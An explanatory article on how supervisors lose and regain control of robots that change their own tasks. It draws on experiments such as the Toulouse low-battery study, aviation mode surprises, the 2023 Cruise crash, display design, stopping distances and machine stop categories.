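# How supervisors lose control when reassigning a robot that has acted on its own, and what safeguards exist

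## What it means to reassign a machine that is already acting

Many robots, vehicles and drones work under supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors the machine as it acts. These machines also change course without an order, for example to return to charge, drive round an obstacle, or break off a flight when the wind rises. A person who wants the machine to stop or do something else must then redirect a system that is already moving towards a goal she may not know about. Engineers have studied parts of this problem since the 1970s. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of semi-automatic underwater vehicles. The problem has come up again with robots that take orders in ordinary language.

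In an invented example, a robot is inspecting fourteen pumps in the basement of a waterworks while a supervisor in the control room watches over it and three other robots. After the ninth pump, the robot's battery falls to 25 percent, so it breaks off the inspection and heads for its charging dock. Its status line on the supervisor's screen still reads "pump inspection". She sees it leave the pump hall, assumes it has finished, and orders it to look for a leak in a valve house 900 metres away.

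She is the robot's supervisor, the person who is responsible for its task and can intervene but does not steer it continuously. Her order is a reassignment, which gives a machine a new task while it is still carrying out an earlier one. In this case, the earlier task is not the one she has in mind. The robot left that one within its authority. Authority is what a machine or person may decide and do, for how long and where, and the waterworks had allowed this robot to leave any task when its charge fell to 25 percent. Leaving also changed the robot's mode, the machine state that determines who is in control and what a given command will do. When the supervisor presses her usual button to send the robot elsewhere, the order takes effect at once during an inspection, but during a return to the dock it waits in a queue until the battery is full.

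"Autonomous" is a poor word for what has gone wrong here because it covers two properties. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) separates self-sufficiency, how far a machine operates without outside help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. The supervisor's trouble comes from the robot's freedom to choose when to go to its dock, not from its skill in finding it.

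### Approving and intervening

Under supervisory control, a machine with sensors, motors and a computer makes its own decisions for short periods and within limited conditions. A person monitors it, reprograms it from time to time and occasionally takes over. In plain teleoperation, the person steers throughout.

Designers can put the supervisor in the loop or on the loop. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) defines a robot with a human in the loop as one that works for a time, then halts and waits for a command. With a human on the loop, the robot can complete the whole task while a supervisor watches and may veto or stop it. Nahavandi's in-the-loop example is the Patriot anti-missile system, which selects a target but does not fire until an operator confirms. His on-the-loop example is the Phalanx naval gun, which finds, tracks and engages targets without confirmation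 once someone has activated it, while the supervisor has an abort button.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by her causal role. When she is in the loop, the process yields no output without her contribution. When she is on the loop, the process runs by default, and she can prevent, change or override what it would otherwise do. They apply these terms to functions rather than to whole machines. One car may need confirmation for each lane change but choose its own route unless someone overrides it. Its emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, so a person can influence it only by adjusting the thresholds beforehand. Similarly, the inspection robot waits for approval before it enters a room where people are working, but it leaves for the dock unless somebody stops it.

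Being on the loop is of little use to a supervisor who lacks the means to intervene. Baum and Laux also require capacity, information and authority. The supervisor at the waterworks has a cancel button and the authority to press it, but she doesn't have the battery reading. Approval can fail too. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes rubber-stamping, in which a person routinely approves every request and so provides no oversight.

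Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) distrust the loop vocabulary altogether in *Humanwashing*, because it lets companies claim human oversight without showing what the human sees or does. They mainly criticize its use for software that makes decisions, such as triage systems. They accept that robots have a real loop, in which information flows in from the sensors and instructions flow back to the motors. For robots, the distinction seems worth keeping as long as it makes clear what the machine will do if the supervisor does nothing.

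Often the supervisor will do nothing, because she is looking at another machine. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, interviewed 27 specialists about the US Defense Department's plan to turn operators of single vehicles into supervisors of several. They focused on monitoring and problem detection, which they consider the most complex parts of supervisory control. They observe that the vehicles will improve, but the people supervising them will have the same limits of attention and memory as today's operators.

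### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of control, from manual to fully automatic. At level 1 the computer offers no help, so the supervisor would read the battery gauge and drive the robot to its dock with a joystick. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if the supervisor approves, so the robot would stop beside pump nine, show "battery low, return to dock?" and wait. At level 8 the computer acts and informs the supervisor only if she asks, which is how the invented robot behaves. At level 10 the computer decides and acts without involving the supervisor.

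Baum and Laux place the break between "in the loop" and "on the loop" at the step from level 5 to level 6. If the supervisor says nothing, the robot stays beside the pump at level 5 but leaves at level 6, where the computer allows a limited time for a veto and then acts.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the scale's original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step", so a level describes one decision, not a whole robot. The inspection robot works at level 8 for charging and at level 5 for entering occupied rooms, and an average of the two would be useless to the supervisor. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than he and Verplank expected. Some critics found no guidance for designers in the scale. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan's later account, replies that the original paper was never intended to provide any.

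The functions in the table are requesting and getting options, selecting, approving and starting an action, and telling the human about it. None of them substitutes a new action for one that has begun, which matters for reassignment. Johnson and colleagues noticed that even a stop function is missing.

### Displaced intentions, faulty orders and orders without effect

Suppose the supervisor sees on her map that the robot is driving the wrong way. At least three different failures would look the same to her.

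The robot's own action may have replaced what the supervisor intended. She wanted fourteen pumps inspected, but the battery rule sent the robot to charge instead of inspecting the last five. Nobody had sent a message that could have been lost. Jiang and Arkin, in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, use the term mixed initiative for teams in which human and robot may each seize control of some part of a mission, from setting its goals to moving the wheels. The waterworks set up such a team, perhaps without thinking of it that way, when it let the robot choose a new goal at 25 percent charge. They regard the handoff between human and robot as a point of vulnerability, though their most striking evidence comes from hospitals, where mistakes in handing over patients have contributed to injuries and deaths. If the supervisor sends the robot back to pump ten and the battery rule turns it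 round again, she is in an authority conflict, in which person and machine pursue incompatible goals through the same controls.

The fault may also lie in the order. The supervisor may word it badly, for example by not saying which of the works' two valve houses she means. She may send it to the wrong robot, or send a clear order that the software interprets in a way she did not mean. The last can happen even when nobody is careless. *ExpressMM* (2026) describes an earlier service robot, CoBot, that let people ask about its current task, cancel that task, insert a new one to run immediately, or schedule one for afterwards. "Go to the valve house" could mean either inserting a task or scheduling one. The supervisor wants her robot to go now, but the robot, in its return mode, schedules the trip for later.

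An order can also arrive intact and have no effect. The robot acknowledges it and the screen shows "valve house", but the robot keeps driving to the dock because its battery routine outranks every travel order. In some newer robots, the cause may be the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *DeRail* (2026), researchers told a robot controlled by such a model to put a bowl on a plate, then changed the instruction to "remain still" while the arm was moving towards the bowl. Over the next 100 steps, the robot's hand travelled 30.7 centimetres and finished 23.8 centimetres from where it had been at the change, even though the researchers had trained the model specifically to associate "remain still" with zero movement. They chose this run because it was close to the aggregate of all 50. They tentatively suggest that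 images of a half-finished task make the model more likely to continue it.

The supervisor needs to know which failure she has, because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another. Repeating the order helps if the radio link dropped it, but not if a battery routine with higher priority is overriding it. If the robot is queueing her orders, sending the same one three times may make it go to the valve house three times. One failure can also lead to another. Because the status line did not show the displaced inspection, she wrote an order suited to an idle robot with plenty of charge.

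### Why a second task is harder than a first

A reassignment starts from whatever state the robot is in, whereas a first assignment usually starts from a known one, with the robot at its dock, its battery full, its gripper empty, and nothing in the building depending on it.

*Dynamic Task Update Benchmark (DTU-Bench)* (2026), a test of how robot arms cope with changed tasks, attributes the difficulty to the robot's progress and its physical state. Some completed work remains useful, as when the old and new tasks both need the same drawer open. Physical state means the robot's posture, its grip and the position of the objects around it. A robot already holding an object keeps its progress if only the destination changes, but it may have to let go and start again if the new task involves a different object.

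Experiments with a real robot arm in *Causeway* (2026) suggest that success at switching tasks depends on what the arm is doing when the new instruction comes. The arm completed each of four tasks in 80 to 100 percent of trials when it did them alone. The researchers then switched instructions between tasks, using seven pairings with five trials of each at every switch point. Switches succeeded in 15 of 35 trials (42.9 percent) when the arm was approaching the first object, 5 of 35 (14.3 percent) just before the grasp, and 6 of 35 (17.1 percent) after the first task was complete. The last two results differ by one trial, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. The drop from the single-task results is hard to dismiss, even with one arm and few trials. Unfinished movement cannot fully explain it, because most switches failed even after the arm had completed the first task.

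An hour earlier, the supervisor at the waterworks could have sent the robot to inspect the valve house without difficulty. Now its gripper holds a vibration probe that belongs in the pump hall, and a gas sensor it set down beside pump nine is still recording. It has enough charge to reach the dock, but not to travel to the valve house, carry out the inspection and return.

The robot has also called the goods lift. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) uses a similar example, in which the goal of reaching a room breaks down into tasks, such as calling an elevator, and these into actions, such as pressing the button. Changing the goal brings new tasks and actions, but it does not cancel the call already made. The lift still comes down to the basement and stays there unless someone remembers to release it, even though the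 robot is now heading somewhere else.

The robot also cannot always switch the moment the order arrives. *CIRRA* (2026), a method for household robots, marks each part of a job as pending, active or done, and records when an interruption may take effect. The robot can interrupt some parts only at the next safe point, and it has to finish others first. An order to switch "immediately" might reasonably allow the inspection robot to put down the probe first.

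Reassignment therefore differs from a simple intervention, which *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026), following Schmidt and Herrmann, treats as a temporary change to an automated process. For example, a driver intervenes by halting automatic parking while a group of preschoolers walks past, and the car then resumes parking. Reassignment leaves the old task unfinished, so somebody has to decide whether pumps ten to fourteen will wait, pass to another robot or go uninspected.

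### From noticing to restoring authority

An article from HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, begins its list of a supervisor's duties with planning the automatic operation, programming the computer and monitoring the result. Reassignment enters that list in the middle. The supervisor is monitoring when the trouble starts, and has to plan again with a machine that is still moving. Her attempt to regain control runs through six steps:

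1. Notice that the robot has left the pumps, and find out why.
2. Choose a response: let it charge, stop it, take over by hand, or give it the new task.
3. Send an order that identifies the right robot and the right valve house, and settles what becomes of the inspection.
4. Check that the robot turns round, and that the battery routine does not turn it back.
5. Limit or withdraw its authority if it keeps leaving inspections at the wrong time, for example by requiring approval before it goes to charge.
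6. Test the changed controls, and restore the authority once they work.

Urgency can change the order of the steps. If the robot is rolling towards a maintenance worker, the supervisor should stop it before finding out why it left the pumps. Some of the work in the fifth step should also be done much earlier, because it is easier to set a limit while the robot is at its dock than when it is halfway to the lift with a probe in its gripper.

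## Noticing that the machine has changed its own task

The waterworks supervisor misread her robot partly because its status line never changed. A status line that updated would help, though perhaps less than expected. In an experiment in Toulouse, three items on the screen changed when a robot broke off its task, but most operators still did not work out what it was doing.

### The robot that drove home

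For *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (2012), Dehais, Causse and colleagues recruited 13 staff of a French aeronautics institute who all had experience operating robots. Each participant sat in a closed room, out of sight of a ground robot in the yard, and worked from a single screen. The upper part showed video from the robot's camera, and smaller displays showed the robot's position on a map, the mission stage, its mode, and the state of its battery and sensors. In "supervised" mode, the robot drove itself from point to point. Participants could take control by moving the joystick, but they lost it when they let go.

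The mission lasted about four minutes. The robot drove to a search area and scanned for a target, a striped metal object with a short message on each side. Once the robot was near the target, the participant saw an on-screen prompt to take over and drive close enough to compare the two sides. During this task an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot set off for base by the shortest route. The battery icon turned orange above the words "Low battery", the mode "Supervised" flashed twice, and the mission stage changed from "Search Target" to "Back to Base".

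The participants should have recognised all this. The researchers had told them the battery might run low, shown them the three changes, and had them practise the correct response once, which was to let the robot go home immediately.

Nine of the 13 participants kept trying to identify the target. Whenever they released the joystick, the robot rolled away, so they took over again and drove it back. They had 50 seconds to find out why. Afterwards, all nine said that the robot had surprised them and that they had not noticed the low battery or the other changes. The remaining four noticed the problem and let the robot leave.

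Eye-tracking data supported these accounts. None of the nine looked at the battery indicator during the conflict, while each of the other four did at least once. The nine spent 95.43 percent of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82.10 percent for the four, and looked at an average of 3.11 areas of the display, compared with 7.75. The heart rates of the nine were 16.77 beats per minute above their resting rates, compared with 3.21 for the four.

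These comparisons are less reliable than their precise figures make them look. The researchers grouped participants by what they did, and one group had only four people, too few for a statistical test between the groups. Those four had also been calmer and had looked around the screen more before the battery event, so the conflict cannot account for the whole difference. Dehais and colleagues concede that chance may have produced some of the persistence in such a small sample. They also tested only one scenario, because none of the other faults participants had rehearsed could create a conflict between person and robot. Participants were also steering by hand when the event occurred. A supervisor of four robots has less reason to stare at one video, but she also has to watch the other three robots.

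### Ten of 14, or nine of 13

*Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes the same mission and the same three display changes, but reports that 10 of 14 participants persisted. *Authority sharing in human-robot systems*, a 2010 workshop paper by the same authors, prints the same table with the same participant codes. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) describes a single experiment, cites both the conference paper and the journal article for it, and gives the result as 9 of 13.

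This is almost certainly one experiment with one participant removed, so adding the two results together would count the same people twice. None of the papers explains the removal. The 2010 table includes one person who persisted despite having looked at the battery icon. Leaving that person out would give exactly the later figures, in which nine people persisted and none of them had looked at the icon, but it is a guess from the arithmetic that this was the participant removed.

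In the older table, seven of the ten who persisted had looked at one or more of the changed items, and three of these had looked at the words "Return to base". Tessier and Dehais write that the relevant information had not been seen, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless "seen" means "taken in". An eye tracker records only where the eyes point, but a brighter icon would still have done little for someone who looked at "Return to base" and went on driving the robot to the target. All four who understood had looked at the battery and at least one of the other two changes. They needed between 6 and 35 seconds.

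### Why the operator fights the machine

The robot changed mode without a command from the participant, who was close to finishing an important task. The joystick still worked, so the participant had no sign that the robot was now following a different plan. The robot just seemed unable to stay in place, and the obvious response was to hold the joystick more firmly.

Tessier and Dehais describe a vicious circle in which the unexpected change leads to an authority conflict, the conflict narrows the operator's attention, and she then misses the information that would explain the change. Dehais and colleagues attribute the narrowing to stress, because the driving had not become visually harder when the conflict began. They also suggest that people find a goal harder to drop the longer they have worked towards it.

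Dehais and colleagues trace this problem to the "automation surprises" that Sarter and Woods described among pilots in the 1990s, in which an autopilot does not behave as the crew expects. One common cause is mode confusion, where a person is wrong about which mode the machine is in and so expects the wrong behavior from it. Some crews have crashed aircraft that were able to fly because they persisted in a minor conflict with the automation instead of using a more direct way to control the flight path.

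In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais reconstruct one such surprise in an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed a function for levelling off there. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched itself into a capture mode to level off smoothly, which disarmed the original function. The pilot then selected a mode that holds a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the capture. Nothing was left to stop the climb, and the aircraft flew past the target altitude. "Oops, it didn't arm," the pilot said. In fact the function had armed, but the autopilot had disarmed it through a mode change he had not ordered.

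Their other case happened by accident in July 2011, during a test of a drone called Ressac. The drone was flying the first leg of its route, towards a waypoint named alpha, when it began to rain. A safety pilot took over with a switch whose position the flight software could not detect. While bringing the drone in to land, he happened to fly over alpha, and the software recorded the first leg as complete. When the rain stopped, he handed control back, and the drone headed for the second waypoint. The team expected it to resume the first leg, so they took its behaviour for a failure and began to panic. None of the three pilots and about a dozen other team members interpreted it correctly.

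The Ressac case is directly relevant to reassignment because a supervisor who briefly steers a machine may change the point its software has reached in the task. When she releases the machine, it continues from wherever the software has got to, though she may assume it will resume where it was when she took over.

### Who may take the controls

To find such conflicts, Pizziol and colleagues use Petri nets, which are diagrams of states and events in which an event can occur only when its conditions hold. They draw the crew's procedure and the machine's program in one diagram and look for events that can no longer happen. With Ressac, the message "waypoint alpha reached" could advance the crew's procedure only while the autopilot was flying. The message arrived during manual flight, so the procedure stayed at leg one while the software moved to leg two. Designers can prevent this by making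 the procedure and the software change state together, or by having the machine inform the person. Pizziol and colleagues consider the second remedy uncertain because the person may miss or misread the message.

Mercier and colleagues model conflict over the controls. They treat anything a plan needs, such as steering, battery charge or a safe distance from obstacles, as a resource. Only one party can use the steering at a time, and when one party gains authority over it, the other loses authority. This authority comes in increasing strengths. With *access*, a party may use the steering when it is free. With *preemptability*, it may take the steering from the other party whenever it needs to. With a *control guarantee*, the other party cannot take the steering back.

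| Person's authority over the steering | Robot's authority over the steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access | Each waits until the other lets go |
| Preemptability | Access | The person can take over at any time and keep control |
| Preemptability | Preemptability | Each can take the steering from the other, without end |
| Preemptability | No access | The robot cannot steer at all |

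Tessier and Dehais place the Toulouse experiment in the third row. The participant took over the steering by moving the joystick, and the robot took it back as soon as the joystick was released. Neither was malfunctioning. The designers had allowed each to interrupt the other but had not decided which should prevail in a conflict.

The model also includes a way software might settle such a conflict. The software first looks for a plan that serves both goals without changing anyone's authority. If there is none, it may shift authority, for instance by letting the robot steer for a time when the person drives too close to an obstacle. If that fails too, it gives up one or more goals. The hard part is surely deciding what should justify a shift in authority, and Mercier and colleagues left that open.

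A second experiment, with 12 participants, tested a milder option in which the software tried to change what the person did. During the conflict, the screen replaced the video for four seconds with the message "Battery failure, robot returning to base". Ten participants released the robot at once. The other two held on for 26 and 50 seconds, and said that they had understood but thought they had time before the battery ran out. Tessier and Dehais later reported the result as 9 of 11, again with one participant fewer.

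The researchers reasoned that another alarm does little for an operator who is already ignoring alarms, while removing the video she is staring at makes her look elsewhere. Ten of 12 people understood with this help, a far higher share than the four of 14 who understood without it, but the researchers did not assign people to the two displays at random. They also did not test the same message over a running video, so the message may have mattered more than the missing video. Blanking the video is acceptable only when the robot can drive safely without the operator, as this one could.

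### When the operator notices and disagrees

An operator may notice a mode change and reject it, sometimes with good reason. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) had 12 volunteers use a wheeled robot to search part of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that represented victims. The robot could take joystick commands or drive itself to a chosen point. In some runs only the operator could switch between these modes, while in others the robot's software could switch them too.

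The mode changed 9.08 times per run on average when only the operator could switch it, and 15.08 times when the software could too. The software made 3.42 of those 15.08 switches, so the operators made about 11.7, more than when only they could switch. Chiou and colleagues believe that many of the extra switches came from a conflict for control, with operators taking it back just after the software took it.

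The software compared the robot's speed with the speed at which an ideal planner would move it towards its goal. If the gap stayed large, the software treated this as poor driving by whoever was in control and switched modes. The designers had foreseen one exception, a robot reversing out of a tight spot, but not an operator driving up to a hazard sign to read it or edging through a doorway narrowed by a box. The software counted both as poor progress and took over, sometimes in the middle of a manoeuvre. It had to wait a couple of seconds between switches, but this did not prevent the tussles over control.

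It is unclear whether the conflict slowed the search. Runs took 327.9 seconds on average when only the operator could switch and 349.5 when the software could too, but the difference could be chance. Runs with more switches by the software took longer, but perhaps only because the software intervened more often when an operator was struggling. In an earlier experiment with a simulated robot, 16 people finished faster when the software could also switch (374.2 seconds against 418.5) and reported less workload. But they had done the slower runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the gain. The simulated task also left less room for detours, and the software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run.

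The operators had little trouble noticing when the mode changed. In the simulation, an alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen notice announced each switch by the software, and the tests with the real robot used the same software and interface. The announcements gave the new mode but not the reason for the switch. Chiou and colleagues suggest explaining each switch and letting either side refuse a handover, for example while the operator is in the middle of a manoeuvre, but they did not test either idea.

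In Toulouse, the robot was following the procedure that the participants had learned, and they should have given way. In the building search, the operator's reasons were often better than the robot's. An instruction to trust the robot would have hampered the search operator, and a rule that the robot always yields would have failed the Toulouse participants. Supervisors need enough information to tell whether they should give way in a particular case.

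### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains why the car moved again. After a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling out of traffic, based on factors such as the impact's location and apparent severity. It could wrongly choose to pull over when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the technical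 causes, found that the car had correctly tracked the pedestrian and the other vehicle but had classified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from the same investigation, concerning the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and the car's own position.

Cruise's remote assistance contractors might in principle have stopped the car. Remote assistance means that a distant person sends answers or guidance to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. What the contractors knew is harder to establish. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), an analysis based on the report that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that they were in Arizona and that the car began pulling over before they could assess the situation. According to interview notes in the Quinn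 Emanuel report, quoted by The Autopian, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

The contractors seem to have learned of the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco learned of it only early the next morning, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote team saw, and The Autopian found it unclear whether anyone would have had time to stop the manoeuvre. The interview notes are the interviewer's summary, not a recording. The legal scholar Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors.

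The crash therefore looks more like Baum and Laux's example of emergency braking, which people can influence only beforehand, and it would be wrong to cite it as a case of remote staff who watched and failed to act. Cruise's technical remedy was also a change made in advance. According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and stated that the new version would have kept the car stationary. California had already suspended Cruise's permits by then.

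The crash shows why a remote assistant's display should include the car's planned movement. A stopped car looks as if it has finished, but this one had only paused before its next manoeuvre, and an assistant could not have known that without seeing the plan. An explanation from the car would also have been misleading, because it would have given the cause as a side impact. A contractor's knowledge is of limited use if it takes until morning to reach the people managing the incident.

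### What the screen should show

After a machine does something nobody requested, its supervisor needs to see what changed, why, what the machine will do next, and what she can still change. This list is inferred from the cases above, and none of the experiments tested a display with all four. At the waterworks, the message might read: "Inspection stopped after pump 9. Battery 25%. Going to dock by goods lift. Pumps 10 to 14 not inspected. Can wait here for 5 minutes. New orders start after charging."

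The first part of the message has to name both the old task and the new one, and it should stay on the screen until the supervisor has dealt with it. In Toulouse, the name of the mode flashed twice and was then one word among many on a crowded display. The message should also appear wherever the supervisor is looking, which may be the video from another robot.

The screen should show the reason for the change next to the change itself. Several Toulouse participants looked at "Return to base" but not at the battery, one looked only at the battery, and none of them understood the change. The screen should also show the evidence behind the reason, such as the battery reading or the last few seconds of camera footage, so that the supervisor can spot a mistake by the machine, such as Cruise's "side impact".

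The screen should show what the machine will do next, including what it will do if the supervisor takes control and then releases it. The Ressac crew would have needed a line such as "on release: fly to second waypoint". The MD-88 pilot needed to know that no armed function would stop the climb any longer. If the machine has halted, the screen should show whether it will stay halted, and for how long.

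Designers seem most likely to leave out the last item. The Toulouse joystick gave control only while someone held it, and the screen offered no way to postpone the return. The two participants who kept the robot after reading the battery message thought they had time, but they had no figure for how long it could safely stay, so they could only guess. The waterworks supervisor should see that she has five minutes, that cancelling the return will leave the robot short of charge, and that an order to go to the valve house will wait in a queue. She can then decide whether to overrule the robot's choice.

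## Choosing whether to wait, stop, take over or reassign

Suppose the supervisor at the waterworks now knows that her robot has left pump nine to charge and can wait for five minutes. She can let it continue, hold it where it is, stop it, steer it by hand, or reassign it to the valve house. The right choice depends on how much she knows, how much time she has, how good the radio link is, and how much of the inspection she wants to keep.

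The supervisor can let the robot continue even when the link is dead, because she doesn't have to send a message. She needs to know where the robot is going and whether it can get there safely. Readings from the last five pumps will be delayed, but she keeps those from the first nine if the software has saved them.

A hold takes one short order. The robot then stands still with its power on and its task in memory. While it waits, the supervisor can find out why it left, but she has to know that it can stay where it is. This robot is using charge it needs to drive to the dock, and if it stops in the door of the goods lift, nobody else can use the lift.

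A stop also takes one message and even less thought, because it ends the movement whatever the task was. Someone must work out beforehand what the robot does when it loses power. A stop may disrupt the inspection more than a hold would, since someone may have to walk down to the basement to restart the robot, and the software may have lost its place in the list of pumps.

Manual control demands the most from the communication link, because video has to reach the supervisor and steering commands have to reach the robot without long delays for as long as she drives. Meanwhile, she neglects the other three robots. Steering a machine can also move its software on to the next part of the task without anyone noticing, as the Ressac crew discovered.

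Reassigning the robot may take only a one-line order, but of the four options it requires the supervisor to know the most beforehand: the battery charge, what the gripper is holding, and who will inspect the remaining pumps. It also puts the most work at risk. The robot arm in the *Causeway* experiments failed most of its switches between tasks. If there is time, holding the robot before reassigning it seems better than reassigning it on the move, because the hold takes one extra message and gives the supervisor a chance to check these details.

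### The distance a late order costs

A machine keeps moving while its supervisor makes up her mind. If it travels at a steady speed until its brakes act and then slows at a constant rate, the distance it covers before coming to rest is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* the total delay and *a* the braking rate. Take a robot moving at 2 metres per second that brakes at 1 metre per second squared. Its supervisor needs 3 seconds to notice a problem and 3.5 to decide what to do, the order takes half a second to arrive, and the robot takes 1 second to respond. The delay is 8 seconds, so the robot travels 16 metres before it starts to brake and another 2 metres while braking.

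The split is invented, but 3.5 seconds is a realistic decision time. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people simulated video from a supply vehicle and from a drone flying ahead of it. When the system asked whether they wanted to take over, they needed 3.57 seconds on average to decide, with a standard deviation of 3.06 seconds, so some people will take much longer. Because the system prompted them, the figure excludes the time a supervisor needs to notice a problem herself.

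| Change to the example | Distance before rest | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 m | |
| Halve the time to send the order | 17.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Double the braking rate | 17 m | 1 m |
| Halve the time to notice | 15 m | 3 m |
| Halve the time to decide | 14.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Halve the speed | 8.5 m | 9.5 m |

The robot travels 2 metres during every second of delay, so the long delays are most worth reducing. In this example, those are the human ones. A perfect radio link would cut the distance travelled by 1 metre, and perfect brakes would cut it by 2. A better alarm, or a display that explains the robot's behaviour, could cut it by more than both together. Slowing the robot cuts it most, and designers could make the robot slow automatically whenever it leaves its task without an order.

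Braking matters more at high speed because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At 16 metres per second, a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared after an 8-second delay travels as far during the delay as it does while braking. PetaPixel's *The Most Hilarious Bloopers From the Robot Games in China* (2026) reports that a humanoid called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, and that the sprinting robots struggled to slow down after the finish. At Tiangong Ultra's average speed of 10.65 metres per second, a robot braking at the same rate would need 57 metres to stop, excluding any delay.

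A supervisor cannot protect someone who steps out 5 metres in front of the robot in the example, but an onboard sensor that triggers the brakes within half a second could, because the robot would then stop in 3 metres.

### Three kinds of stop

The supervisor also needs to know what her stop button does. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, summarises them:

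- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

In a category 0 stop, the machine may not stop where people expect. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint of the arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path until it is still. Other machines coast after they lose power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until the machine has stopped moving.

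An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, according to a manual from the motor maker JVL. It must also override every other function in every mode, so the waterworks robot may queue a travel order until its battery is full, but not an emergency stop. Category 2 corresponds roughly to the supervisor's hold. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, operators may not rely on a category 2 stop to shut a machine down when there is danger.

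A supervisor who has only an emergency stop will probably use it every time the robot needs to stop. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, adds a "normal stop". IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy, describes this as a way to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. The robot should carry out a normal stop safely, for example without accidentally releasing its load.

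The load a machine carries is one reason why removing power can be dangerous. A gripper that needs power to stay closed will drop whatever it holds. A quadcopter falls when its rotors stop, and a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in midair even with full power. Each machine needs a safe state, which is a condition it can enter and hold with acceptable risk. This does not always mean standing still or turning the power off. For a quadcopter, it may mean landing at a clear spot. Hovering works only temporarily because it drains the battery.

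### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A two-legged humanoid stays upright because its motors constantly correct its balance. *Beyond the Collision*, a trade article in Machine Design, argues that a category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the motors, can make such a robot fall, and that the fall may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The robot could land on someone who has run up to help.

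A Category 1 stop seems suitable if the software that controls the robot's balance still works, because the robot could crouch or sit down before the power goes off. If that software has failed, the robot may not be able to crouch, and somebody has to choose between letting it fall and leaving it powered and moving unpredictably. That choice depends on the robot's weight and on who is within reach, so the maker and the site operator should settle it before the robot is switched on.

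Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots that move around industrial sites. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving about, and ISO 13482 does not cover robots in industrial settings. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is now working on a standard, ISO/CD 25785-1, for industrial robots "with actively controlled stability", including two-legged and four-legged ones. It was still a committee draft in June 2026. According to the draft's summary, such a robot "could become unstable in the absence of power", but the summary does not specify how the robot should stop.

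Even when finished, it will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it will leave out robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. The IEEE Humanoid Study Group, a group of experts convened by an engineering association, looked at humanoids in a wider range of places. Prather writes in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that the group's report calls for new tests of stability and of how robots fall. The report is a plan for future standards, so a maker cannot yet certify a humanoid against it.

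At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, a visitor filmed a humanoid robot collapsing and rolling about on the floor, according to *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (РИА Новости, 2026), a Russian news agency report based on the Chinese portal Cnwest. Staff from the stand tried to bring it under control and failed. The incident drew attention to the problem, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

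NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) adds that the remote-control connection had "reportedly" failed first and that engineers "appeared to struggle" to switch the robot off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) repeats the claim about the connection without naming a source. The summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) is AI-generated and gives only "technical failures" as the cause, though the entry may look more authoritative because it is in an international incident database.

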